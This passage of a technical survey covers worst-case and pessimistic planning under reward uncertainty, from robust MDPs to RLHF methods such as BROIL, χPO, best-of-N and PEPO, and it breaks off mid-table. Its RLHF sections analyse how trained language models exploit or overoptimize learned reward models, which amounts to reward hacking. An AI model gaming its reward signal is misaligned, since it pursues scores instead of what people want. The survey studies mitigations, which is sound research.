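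Infra-Bayesian agents are less prone to paralysis because a prior over hypotheses limits the influence of each one. A hypothesis whose worst-case value is the same whatever the agent does has no effect on the choice. If A, B and C in the three-model example are separate hypotheses, the agent averages them and chooses New, as a Bayesian would, with no special protection against model C. If all three are in one set, the agent is protected against C but again refuses to try New. The designer therefore has to decide which uncertainties to average and which to treat as worst cases, since the update rule does not determine this.

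Both approaches also depend on what the agent can represent. Cohen and Hutter's theorems assume that the true environment is on the agent's list. They note that listing all computable stochastic environments would make this assumption harmless, but no real agent could search such a list. Infra-Bayesian guarantees need only one hypothesis whose set contains the true environment. This assumption is much weaker, but it can still fail. If every hypothesis puts Risky's success probability at 0.6 or more and the true value is 0.2, the agent expects at least 5.4 from Risky but earns 1.8 on average.

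Cohen and Hutter maintain that the mentor sets a floor on the agent's capability, while safety comes from pessimism. This is accurate for the agent's own actions, since the safety theorem holds for any mentor. But preventing a catastrophe altogether also requires a mentor who won't cause one, including when the agent defers because every option looks disastrous. Cohen and Hutter argue that people may avoid complicated failures because they would never stumble into them, even if they couldn't recognize the steps leading there. This favors a mentor who acts over a supervisor who must spot danger and intervene, but it is less reassuring once the agent has led the mentor somewhere unfamiliar.

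## Uncertain rewards in a known environment

When the agent knows where its actions lead and is unsure only how good the results are, worst-case planning is much easier and doesn't need rectangular sets. A household robot, for instance, may know exactly how its motors move it but not how much its owner minds wheel marks on the carpet. Uncertain transitions are harder to plan for because they affect where the agent goes as well as what it earns.

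### Why rewards are easier than transitions

Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. This *state-action frequency* is the share of discounted time used in the coverage coefficient, divided by $1-\gamma$. The policy's return is $\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, which is linear in the rewards. Changing a reward does not affect the frequencies, but a different transition probability can alter them for every state that follows.

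The frequencies satisfy a flow equation for each state $s'$,

$$\sum_a d(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a),$$

where $p_0$ is the starting distribution. The left side counts discounted visits to $s'$, and the right side counts the ways of getting there. Conversely, as Grand-Clément shows, any nonnegative $d$ that satisfies these equations belongs to a stationary policy, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $d(s,a)/\sum_b d(s,b)$. A policy that remembers past states and actions satisfies the same equations. Some stationary policy therefore has the same frequencies, and the same return under every reward function at once. Such memory can't improve the worst case, however the rewards in different states are linked.

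If there are $K$ candidate reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_K$, the planner can find the best guaranteed return with a linear program:

$$\max_{d\ge 0,\;t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad t \le \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)\ \text{ for every } i,$$

together with the flow equations. The variable $t$ is a floor under the returns, and each candidate adds one constraint. If linear inequalities define the set of rewards, duality again gives a linear program.

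The solution may be a randomized policy. Suppose there is one state and two actions, and the rewards are either (1, 0) or (0, 1). With $\gamma = 0.9$, the frequencies sum to 10. The constraints require $t$ to be at most the frequency of each action, so the best floor is 5. The agent achieves it by choosing each action with probability 1/2 at every step, whereas a policy that always takes the same action guarantees 0. Linked rewards can also make the best action in a state depend on where the agent started, which is why the program includes $p_0$.

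The problem is even easier if the agent has probabilities for the candidate reward functions and wants the highest average return. Because the return is linear in the reward function, the agent can average the candidates and solve one ordinary MDP. For uncertain transitions, averaging the transition models gave the wrong answer.

### Agents that see their rewards

The result above assumes that the agent remembers only states and actions. In the coin-toss example, an agent that also sees its rewards can learn from its first action which candidate is true, as in the earlier example of two models with swapped destinations. This agent earns a total of $\tfrac12 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 9.5, under either candidate.

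As in that example, the advantage disappears if the set also contains every weighted average of the two candidates, and the guarantee falls back to 5. Grand-Clément proves that observing the rewards does not raise the best guarantee for any closed, bounded and convex set of rewards. The linear program gives the same answer for a list of candidates as for all their averages, so it can understate what an observing agent could guarantee if the true reward is on the list. This makes no difference in many applications, such as a robot that never sees its owner's true reward while it works.

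### Taking the worst reward at every step

A planner can also put the worst case inside the backup, choosing the least favourable rewards separately in each state. For a fixed policy, it is easy to compare this with the static worst case. Write $d^\pi(s)$ for the discounted visits to state $s$ and $r^\pi(s)$ for the policy's average reward there. The nested and static values are

$$\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,\min_{r\in\mathcal R} r^\pi(s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\,\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,r^\pi(s).$$

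The nested and static values use the same state visits because the transitions are known. The nested value is again never above the static one, and the two are equal exactly when a single reward function is worst in every state that the policy visits. Both independent and linked rewards can meet this condition. For example, if one unknown price multiplies every cost, the highest price is worst in every state.

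When different states have different worst cases, the backup is too conservative. Suppose the robot's owner minds marks on either the carpet or the tiles, but not both. Crossing the surface the owner cares about carries a penalty of 10, and the direct route crosses each surface once. Without discounting, the direct route's total penalty is 10 under either hypothesis, but the backup adds a penalty for each surface and gets 20. If a detour over bare concrete has a penalty of 15, a robot using the backup takes the detour, although the direct route has a lower penalty under both hypotheses.

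If the reward for each state-action pair can vary independently within its own range, the worst case is that every pair gives its lowest reward. The planner can then solve an ordinary MDP with those rewards.

### Reward robustness as regularization

Many reinforcement learning methods *regularize* the policy, meaning they add a penalty that discourages it from becoming too deterministic or moving too far from another policy. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) shows that regularized MDPs are a special case of robust MDPs with uncertain rewards. In these robust MDPs, the possible rewards for different actions in the same state depend on each other, but those in different states are independent.

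The simplest uncertainty set is a Euclidean ball, in which the errors in a state's rewards form a vector of length at most $\rho$. The adversary lowers the expected reward most by pointing this vector directly opposite the policy's vector of action probabilities, which reduces the reward by $\rho\,\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|_2$. With two actions, the norm is 1 for a deterministic choice and about 0.71 when both are equally likely, so the worst case penalizes determinism. With $\rho = 1$, the agent takes the better action about 69% of the time when the two actions' scores differ by 0.5, and always when they differ by 1 or more.

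A common alternative penalizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a *reference policy* $\pi_0$, to which the designer wants the new policy to stay close. Let $\delta_a$ be the error in the reward for action $a$ in some state, and allow all errors for which

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{-\delta_a/\tau} \le 1.$$

The logarithm of this sum is then at most zero. By Jensen's inequality,

$$0 \;\ge\; \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{-\delta_a/\tau}}{\pi(a)} \;=\; -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \frac1\tau\sum_a\pi(a)\,\delta_a.$$

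Rearranging shows that the average error is at least $-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. The errors $\delta_a = -\tau\log(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$ are in the set and attain this bound, so the worst-case reward equals the nominal reward minus the penalty. For example, the reference policy might choose between two actions by a fair coin toss, while the new policy takes the first with probability 0.8. If $\tau = 1$, the adversary lowers the first reward by 0.47 and raises the second by 0.92. The average loss under the new policy is 0.19, which equals the divergence.

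Derman and colleagues use the equivalence to save computation, since policy iteration for these robust problems can be as fast as for regularized ones. The equivalence also shows which errors the penalty covers. With $\tau = 1$, the adversary can lower the reward of an action that the reference policy takes once in a thousand times by at most $\log 1{,}000$, or 6.9. If the estimate for that action is 10 too high, the true reward lies outside the uncertainty set. The designer chose $\tau$ and $\pi_0$, and the equivalence does not ensure that they match the actual size of the errors.

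### When transitions are uncertain too

If the transitions can also vary, the frequencies depend on the model, so the return is no longer linear in the unknowns. The linear program no longer applies, and the planner must again use backups and rectangular sets; the hardness results apply when the sets are not rectangular. Derman and colleagues find that the penalty in the regularized version then depends on the value function as well as the policy.

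Rectangularity may not be enough to make the worst case efficient to compute if rewards depend on the next state. The expected reward for an action is then a sum of transition probabilities multiplied by rewards, so finding the worst case means minimizing over products of two unknowns. Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a single policy can be NP-hard even if the uncertainty set is convex and treats states independently.

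His proof needs only one time step. The adversary chooses a probability for each vertex of a graph, and the reward for landing on a vertex is minus the total probability of its neighbours. The adversary's best choice is to spread the probability evenly over the largest group of vertices that are all connected to each other. If that group has $k$ members, the expected reward is $-1 + 1/k$. Computing the worst case would therefore give $k$, and finding $k$ is a standard NP-hard problem. The difficulty disappears if rewards don't depend on the next state, because the set of expected rewards and transitions is then convex whenever the original set is.

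### The baseline problem

Worst-case planning compares values computed under different reward functions. If the reward functions are inferred from human judgements about which behaviour is better, these values may not share a common zero point.

Suppose one hypothesis gives actions A and B rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 10 and 11. The worst case is 1 for A and 0 for B, so maximin chooses A. Subtracting 20 from both rewards in the second hypothesis makes them −10 and −9. These are now the worst cases, so maximin chooses B. Allowing randomization doesn't change either choice. B's reward still exceeds A's by 1 under the second hypothesis, so comparing A with B can't identify the constant. The agent's choice therefore depends on an arbitrary constant in how someone wrote or fitted the reward function.

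This problem affects criteria that single out the bad hypotheses, including CVaR. It doesn't affect the average over hypotheses, because subtracting a constant from one hypothesis lowers both averages equally.

One remedy is to measure each policy's gain over a fixed reference policy:

$$G_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\big(d^\pi(s,a) - d^{\pi_0}(s,a)\big)\,r_i(s,a).$$

Both sets of frequencies sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so adding a constant to every reward in $r_i$ leaves the gain unchanged. The gain is still linear in $d^\pi$, and the planner can use it in the same linear program. (If a policy can end the episode early, the sums may differ. But a constant reward per step then changes which policies are best, and comparing episodes of different lengths can reveal it.)

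With a uniform reference, the gains under the two hypotheses are 0.5 and −0.5 for A and −0.5 and 0.5 for B, whether or not the constant is subtracted. The maximin choice is an even mixture of A and B, which is the reference itself and guarantees a gain of 0. Subtracting a baseline removes the dependence on the constant but makes the agent's choice depend on the reference. If the reference always took A, the agent would choose A, and likewise for B.

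*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) applies the same idea, with the task's demonstrator as the reference. This makes sense if the demonstrator is competent, because the agent departs from the demonstrations only when the likely gain justifies the risk.

A common baseline doesn't set the scale of each hypothesis's rewards. Multiplying all of the second hypothesis's rewards by 100 would preserve its ranking of A and B but make it dominate any average across hypotheses. Designers often set the scale by convention, for instance by requiring each reward function's weight vector to have length 1.

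### Planning with a posterior over rewards

An agent can infer a posterior distribution over reward functions instead of treating all candidates alike. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does this from demonstrations, although many reward functions usually explain the same behaviour. *Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted. The agent then plans for the worst case. Brown and colleagues object that planning this way can be too cautious, and give the example of a robot that always avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it might be lava.

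Their method, BROIL, maximizes a mixture of the average return and the CVaR over reward functions:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_i[\rho_i(\pi)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(\rho_i(\pi)),$$

where $\rho_i(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return, or its gain over the demonstrator, under reward function $i$. Here $\lambda = 1$ ignores risk and $\lambda = 0$ considers only the worst fraction $\beta$ of reward functions. Using the threshold formula for CVaR, Brown and colleagues turn the problem into the linear program

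$$\max_{d\ge0,\;z}\;\lambda\sum_i p_i\rho_i + (1-\lambda)\Big[z - \frac1\beta\sum_i p_i\,(z-\rho_i)_+\Big],$$

subject to the flow equations, where $p_i$ is the probability of reward function $i$. Static CVaR over random outcomes required adding the accumulated reward to the state. Here the risk concerns only which reward function is true, and each $\rho_i$ is linear in the frequencies, so the original states are enough.

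In Brown and colleagues' first experiment, a factory decides whether to repair an ageing machine. Repairs have a fairly predictable cost, while neglect is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive. They drew 2,000 reward functions and set $\beta$ to 1%. The risk-neutral policy never repaired the machine. The policy optimized only for the tail sometimes repaired it in the second and third of four stages and always in the last. Intermediate policies had a slightly lower average return but a much better return in the tail.

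In the second experiment, the choice of baseline changed the agent's route. The agent saw one demonstration in a grid of red and white cells with unknown penalties, and the demonstrator crossed only white cells. When the agent considered only the worst 5% of reward functions, it took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might carry penalties too and the longer route crossed more of them. When it instead measured its gains over the demonstrator, it avoided red cells entirely.

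BROIL performed better, both on average and in the tail, than two earlier methods, one of them a pure maximin method. But Brown and colleagues scored all the methods on the same posterior that BROIL optimizes, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the methods would perform under the owner's true reward.

**Larger problems.** The linear program needs a finite list of states and known transitions. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements by improving a neural network policy in small steps. After each batch of trials, the agent scores the same trials under every reward function, finds the worst-scoring fraction $\beta$ of the functions, and gives those more weight in the next step. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, a reward function in the worst fraction gets 21 times as much weight as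 an equally likely one outside it. The method takes more computation than ordinary training but no more trials.

Two of the tasks taught a robot through a few comparisons between demonstrations. In TrashBot it had to collect rubbish while staying out of a grey border. In Reacher, an arm had to reach a target, and the test put an unfamiliar region in the way. Bayesian REX, a method that infers a posterior and optimizes its average, provides the most informative comparison because PG-BROIL, the new method, used it to obtain its own posterior:

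| Average per episode | Bayesian REX | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: rubbish collected | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 8.4 ± 0.5 |
| TrashBot: steps in the grey border | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |
| Reacher: steps in the unfamiliar region | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 1.7 ± 7.2 |
| Reacher: steps at the target | 94.5 ± 70.1 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

The ranges are one standard deviation. In TrashBot, the average reward function gave about as much reward for being in the white area as for picking up rubbish, so the robot gained little by collecting rubbish. Many individual reward functions penalized the white area, so the robot did collect rubbish when its policy also had to do well under them.

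Javed and colleagues report the TrashBot results for $\lambda = 0.8$, the best of several values they tried. Choosing $\lambda$ this way requires access to the true reward. The Reacher results come from only three random seeds. Training became unstable when $\lambda$ was close to 0. In a navigation task, the policy trained at $\lambda = 0$ did worse than the one trained at 0.2, both on average and in the tail.

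### Caution in unfamiliar states

An agent may know its rewards well in familiar states but have to guess them in new ones. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) trains many neural networks to predict rewards from the same familiar data. Their predictions tend to agree on familiar states and differ on new ones. The planner repeatedly draws $N$ networks, averages the rewards predicted by the $k$ that are worst for the current policy, and improves the policy under that average. As $N$ grows, this approximates CVaR at level $k/N$.

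The first task uses images of handwritten digits. The agent gets a reward of 1 for naming the digit correctly and 0 for a wrong answer, and it can always ask for help for a reward of 0.25. It then sees images of clothing. If 60% of the networks predict a reward of 1 for calling a boot a 5 and the rest predict 0 for every digit, the average prediction for answering 5 is 0.6, which favours that answer over asking for help. The lowest prediction among 20 networks is almost certain to be 0, which favours asking for help.

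With $k = 1$ and $N = 20$, the agent asked for help on 89% of clothing images when the planner chose the worst network separately for each image, but on only 29% when the planner chose the network that was worst on average over the images. This is again the difference between nested and static evaluation, since a network that is pessimistic about boots may be optimistic about shirts. On familiar digits, the agent asked for help less than 2% of the time.

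In a second task, no action is always safe. Answering with digit $a$ earns a reward of $a+1$ if correct and $-(a+2)/9$ if wrong, so a random guess loses 0.1 on average for every digit, but a wrong answer loses more for higher digits. The robust agents chose lower digits on clothing images, without explicit instruction that these were the cautious answers.

Caution also depended on having enough data. With 1% of the training images and noisy rewards, more robust settings did not make the agent ask for help more often, because the networks had not yet learned that asking for help reliably brings a reward. The baseline problem does not arise in these tasks because the networks learn from numerical rewards with a fixed zero.

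Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that the method converges to a robust policy when the transitions are known, even in tasks that never end. Their implementation stores a separate policy entry for each state and evaluates each policy exactly, which limits it to small problems.

One such problem is a driving game in which obstacles appear only beside the road during training but on the road in the test. The risk-neutral agent drove at almost full speed. The robust agents slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, because some networks had generalized the penalty for collisions from the roadside to the road. If every network had predicted that obstacles on the road were harmless, no choice of $k$ and $N$ would have protected the car.

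## Pessimism about learned reward models

Writing down a numerical reward for a helpful response is hard, but people can usually pick the better of two responses. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses such comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a function that scores responses, and then trains a language model to produce responses with high scores. This training is prone to maximization bias because it favours responses that the reward model overestimates. A pessimistic method therefore lowers the scores of responses for which the comparisons provide little information.

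### From comparisons to a trained policy

A language model is a policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ that gives the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. In the standard pipeline, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe, the model first learns to imitate good answers and becomes the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Annotators then compare pairs of responses. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that they prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability

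$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}},$$

so a reward difference of 1 corresponds to a preference of 73%. The reward model $\hat r$ is the function that makes the observed choices most likely. Because the choices depend only on differences, they leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, which is the source of the baseline problem.

The second stage maximizes the learned reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

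$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb E_\pi[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The solution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$.

The reward model often scores only the finished response. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), for example, the score arrives with the final token. Generating a token just appends it to the text, so transitions are known unless a user or a tool replies partway through. Many analyses therefore treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. Pessimism then changes only the reward and does not compound through multi-step backups.

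*Overoptimization* means continuing to train after a higher learned reward no longer goes with a higher true reward. Gao and coauthors demonstrated it in 2022, using a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. As training continued, the gold score rose and then fell.

### The worst reward consistent with the comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is linear, $r^*(x,y) = \theta^*\cdot\phi(x,y)$, with known features $\phi$ such as the last hidden layer of a language model. From $n$ comparisons they compute the most likely parameters $\hat\theta$ and the matrix

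$$\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\phi(x_i,y_i)-\phi(x_i,y_i')\big)\big(\phi(x_i,y_i)-\phi(x_i,y_i')\big)^\top,$$

which is large in directions in which the compared responses often differed. Let $\Sigma_\lambda$ be $\Sigma$ plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. With high probability, $\theta^*$ lies in the confidence set of all $\theta$ for which $(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Sigma_\lambda(\theta-\hat\theta) \le f^2$. The radius $f$ shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features.

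Let $z_\pi$ be a policy's average feature vector minus a fixed reference vector $v$. Its lowest reward in the confidence set, measured relative to $v$, is

$$L(\pi) = \hat\theta\cdot z_\pi - f\sqrt{z_\pi^\top\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}z_\pi}.$$

Zhu and colleagues choose the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $L$. If the set contains $\theta^*$, then for any comparison policy $\pi$

$$\theta^*\cdot z_\pi - \theta^*\cdot z_{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \theta^*\cdot z_\pi - L(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \theta^*\cdot z_\pi - L(\pi) \;\le\; 2f\sqrt{z_\pi^\top\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}z_\pi}.$$

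The argument is the same as for lower confidence bounds on actions, except that the last step relies on both $\theta^*$ and the worst parameters for $\pi$ being in the set. The loss again depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. Annotators preferred B to A in 240 of 400 comparisons and C to A in 3 of 4. The fitted rewards relative to A are 0.41 for B and 1.10 for C, so a greedy policy chooses C. The standard errors are about 0.10 for B and 1.15 for C. Subtracting two standard errors from each reward gives 0.20 for B and −1.21 for C, while A stays at 0, so a pessimistic policy chooses B.

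These scores use A as the reference. If C were the reference, it would score 0 and the other two would score about −3, so the pessimistic policy would choose C. Subtracting $v$ leaves the greedy policy unchanged but can change the pessimistic one, although Zhu and colleagues remark that it does not change the policy. Their rule of thumb is to use the most common feature vector in the data, which here is A's.

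They also show that a greedy policy can fail at any sample size. In a problem with four actions, its expected loss stays at 0.1 or more, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. But the constants are large, and the radius grows exponentially with the range of rewards. This is because annotators almost always choose a response that is much better, so their choices give little information about how much better it is. With rewards between −5 and 5, 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, $f$ is about 30 times an unspecified constant.

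The formula also requires fixed features, but training usually changes the whole network. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adds that multi-turn versions also need confidence sets for transitions, which leads to robust MDPs that researchers do not consider scalable for language models.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply a similar distance to a neural reward model. They train the model to discard information that does not help predict preferences, then penalize responses whose internal representations are far from those of the reference policy's responses. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 judged to exploit the reward model were consistently outliers by this measure. They describe the penalty as equivalent to a pessimistic objective, but unlike that of Zhu and colleagues,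 it measures distance from the reference policy's responses rather than from the responses annotators compared. The penalty also applies to unusual answers that are truly better.

### A stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy

The Kullback-Leibler penalty in standard training is already a form of pessimism, since it equals a worst case over a set of reward errors. But these errors grow only logarithmically with how much the policy raises a response's probability. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this penalty is too weak and propose the chi-squared divergence.

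Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the reference policy, and let $C^\pi = \mathbb E_\pi[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ measure coverage. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\big|\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r - r^*]\big| = \Big|\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\hat r - r^*)\Big]\Big| \le \sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon^2} \le \frac\beta2\,C^\pi + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

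So the learned reward minus the right-hand side is a lower bound on the true reward. Since $C^\pi$ is one plus the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, maximizing the learned reward with a penalty on that divergence maximizes a lower bound. The resulting policy loses at most $2\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon^2}$ relative to a comparison policy $\pi$, if the designer chooses the best $\beta$ for $\pi$.

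For example, suppose there are two prompts with two possible responses each. On the first prompt, the reference policy produces a worthless response with probability 1 in 10,000, and the reward model scores that response at 10. The other response has a true and learned reward of 5. On the second prompt, one response has a reference probability of 10% and a true reward 1 higher than the other's. The table shows the probability of each response after training.

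| Penalty | Overestimated response | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler, $\beta=0.5$ | 69% | 45% |
| Kullback-Leibler, $\beta=1$ | 1.5% | 23% |
| Chi-squared, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.11% | 28% |

Doubling the Kullback-Leibler penalty mostly removes the error but also halves the probability of the better response. The chi-squared penalty does better on both prompts. In general, the chi-squared penalty lets a response's probability grow by a factor of at most about $1+R/\beta$, where $R$ is the range of rewards, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ for the Kullback-Leibler penalty. For $R/\beta = 10$, these factors are 11 and 22,026.

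Huang, Zhan and colleagues build the penalty into direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that doesn't train a separate reward model. The standard solution implies that the difference between two responses' rewards equals the difference in their $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and fits the policy directly. Their method, χPO, replaces $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The added $z$ comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm remains because the chi-squared penalty alone can set probabilities to zero, which would invalidate the substitution.

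With $n$ comparisons, the loss of χPO relative to a policy $\pi$ is at most of order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^\pi\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration and $V$ bounds the reward differences they imply. The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, responses drawn from the reference policy, and a policy class that contains the best regularized policy. It also requires tuning $\beta$ to $C^\pi$, which is unknown. Without that knowledge, $C^\pi$ replaces its square root. At $R = 5$ the factor $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000, so the result says more about which policies the data can support than about how many comparisons to buy.

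### Choosing among sampled answers

Pessimism can also apply after training. *Best-of-N* sampling draws $N$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. In the first prompt above, it returns the worthless response whenever that response is among the samples. Using more computation to draw more samples therefore makes a worthless answer more likely, with a probability of 1% for 100 samples, 10% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000.

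Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-N can be optimal with a well-chosen $N$ and strong coverage but degrades once $N$ is too large. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses rejection sampling to draw from the policy that is optimal under a chi-squared penalty. It accepts each draw with probability proportional to the amount by which its learned reward exceeds a cutoff. At $\beta = 0.5$, this method would return the worthless response 0.11% of the time, however many samples were available.

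In tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ increased, even though the learned reward kept rising. The accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism did not fall, but someone still has to choose the strength of its penalty.

### When the source of the comparisons is unknown

The guarantee for χPO assumes that the reference policy generated the responses that annotators compared. But developers often use comparisons between responses from other models, whose output probabilities they cannot compute. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEPO, an ensemble method for this setting.

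PEPO splits the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains one member of an ensemble on each, using a slightly cautious version of DPO. It weights each response by the lowest probability that any member assigns to it, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If two members assign three responses probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the weights before rescaling are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and the response on which the members agree becomes the most likely. The full method first subtracts each member's average score on the other members' data, so that their scores share a baseline before the minimum is taken. To sample a response, PEPO draws from one member and accepts the draw with probability equal to the unscaled weight divided by that member's probability. Sampling takes longer on prompts where the members disagree.

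The loss relative to a policy $\pi$ is at most of order $\sqrt{C^\pi e^{R}|X||A|^2/N}$ for $N$ comparisons, $|X|$ prompts and $|A|$ responses, where $C^\pi$ now measures coverage by the unknown data source. Tuning does not require knowing $C^\pi$. But the proof treats every prompt and response as a separate table entry, which is unrealistic for language. It also requires

$$L \ge \tfrac72\log\big(|X||A|^2/\delta\big)$$

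members. Even a single prompt with two responses needs 16 members at 95% confidence, while the experiments worked best with two or three. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the experimental results.

These results are still encouraging. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many language models. DPO's win rate against the initial model rose in the first few passes over the data and then dropped, while PEPO's levelled off. At each method's best stopping point, the win rates in percent were:

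| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with imitation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

The last method adds a term that rewards imitating responses in the data. The error ranges reflect variation between prompts, not between training runs. PEPO used a faster token-by-token approximation instead of exact sampling. Barla and colleagues point out that PEPO suits only the last stage of training, because it produces a sampling procedure, not a single network that can be trained further.

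### Mean, minimum or variance penalty

Ensembles of reward models are an older approach. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the members' scores for a response: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They argue that taking the minimum prevents overoptimization as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward.

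That argument fails even when every score has a common baseline. Suppose response A has a true reward of 5 and two members score it at 5 and 1, while response B has a true reward of 2 and they score it at 2 and 9. One member is right about each response. The minimum is 1 for A and 2 for B, so switching from A to B raises the learned reward but lowers the true reward from 5 to 2. When the minimum is a valid lower bound, the true reward is at least that high, but it may still be lower than what the agent already had.

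Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They replace the single score for each response with a distribution of possible rewards, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A *robust* calculation lets an adversary change this distribution at a cost of $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The resulting score is the entropic risk with coefficient $1/\beta$:

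$$-\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \dots$$

Their Bayesian calculation instead gives

$$\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{r/\beta}\big] = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \dots$$

Both signs are correct, so uncertainty raises the score in the Bayesian version and lowers it in the robust one. For a normal distribution, the series stop after the variance term.

The positive sign arises because Hahami and colleagues assume that a response counts as "optimal" with probability $e^{r/\beta}$ and average this exponential over possible rewards, which favours responses with a small chance of a very high reward. Bayesian uncertainty alone does not produce this bonus. Expected reward is linear in the reward function, so maximising expected reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference policy requires only $\mu$, with no correction.

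The robust formula approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows large and the minimum as $\beta$ approaches zero. The variance penalty is exact for normal distributions but can be badly wrong for others. For example, suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 4, and the other two flag it with a score of −1. The mean is 3 and the variance is 4.

| $\beta$ | Robust formula | Mean minus $\sigma^2/2\beta$ | Bayesian formula |
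|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.52 | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 3.78 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −7.00 | 3.96 |

If all ten models score another response at 2, the robust formula ranks the flagged response above it at $\beta = 5$ and below it at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.2$, the variance penalty gives the flagged response a score of −7, far below any model's score for it.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance penalty with coefficient $1/2\beta$ as a default, because a small ensemble estimates anything beyond the variance poorly. Even the variance estimate from five members has a relative error of about 71%. They set the adversary's $\beta$ equal to the coefficient of the training penalty for simplicity, but acknowledge that the two can differ, so the derivation supports the form of the variance penalty more than its size.

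Under all these rules, the worst reward model can also differ from one response to the next, whereas Zhu and colleagues apply a single worst parameter vector to the whole policy. This is again the difference between nested and static evaluation.

### Experiments with ensembles

Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduce but do not eliminate the exploitation of reward models. The table shows some of their results for training a helpful assistant. The members of each ensemble differed only in their fine-tuning. The numbers are the trained policies' scores from a separate evaluation model, and $\lambda$ is the coefficient of the Kullback-Leibler penalty.

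| Combination rule | Small models, $\lambda=0.025$ | Small models, $\lambda=0.05$ | Large models, $\lambda=0.025$ | Large models, $\lambda=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
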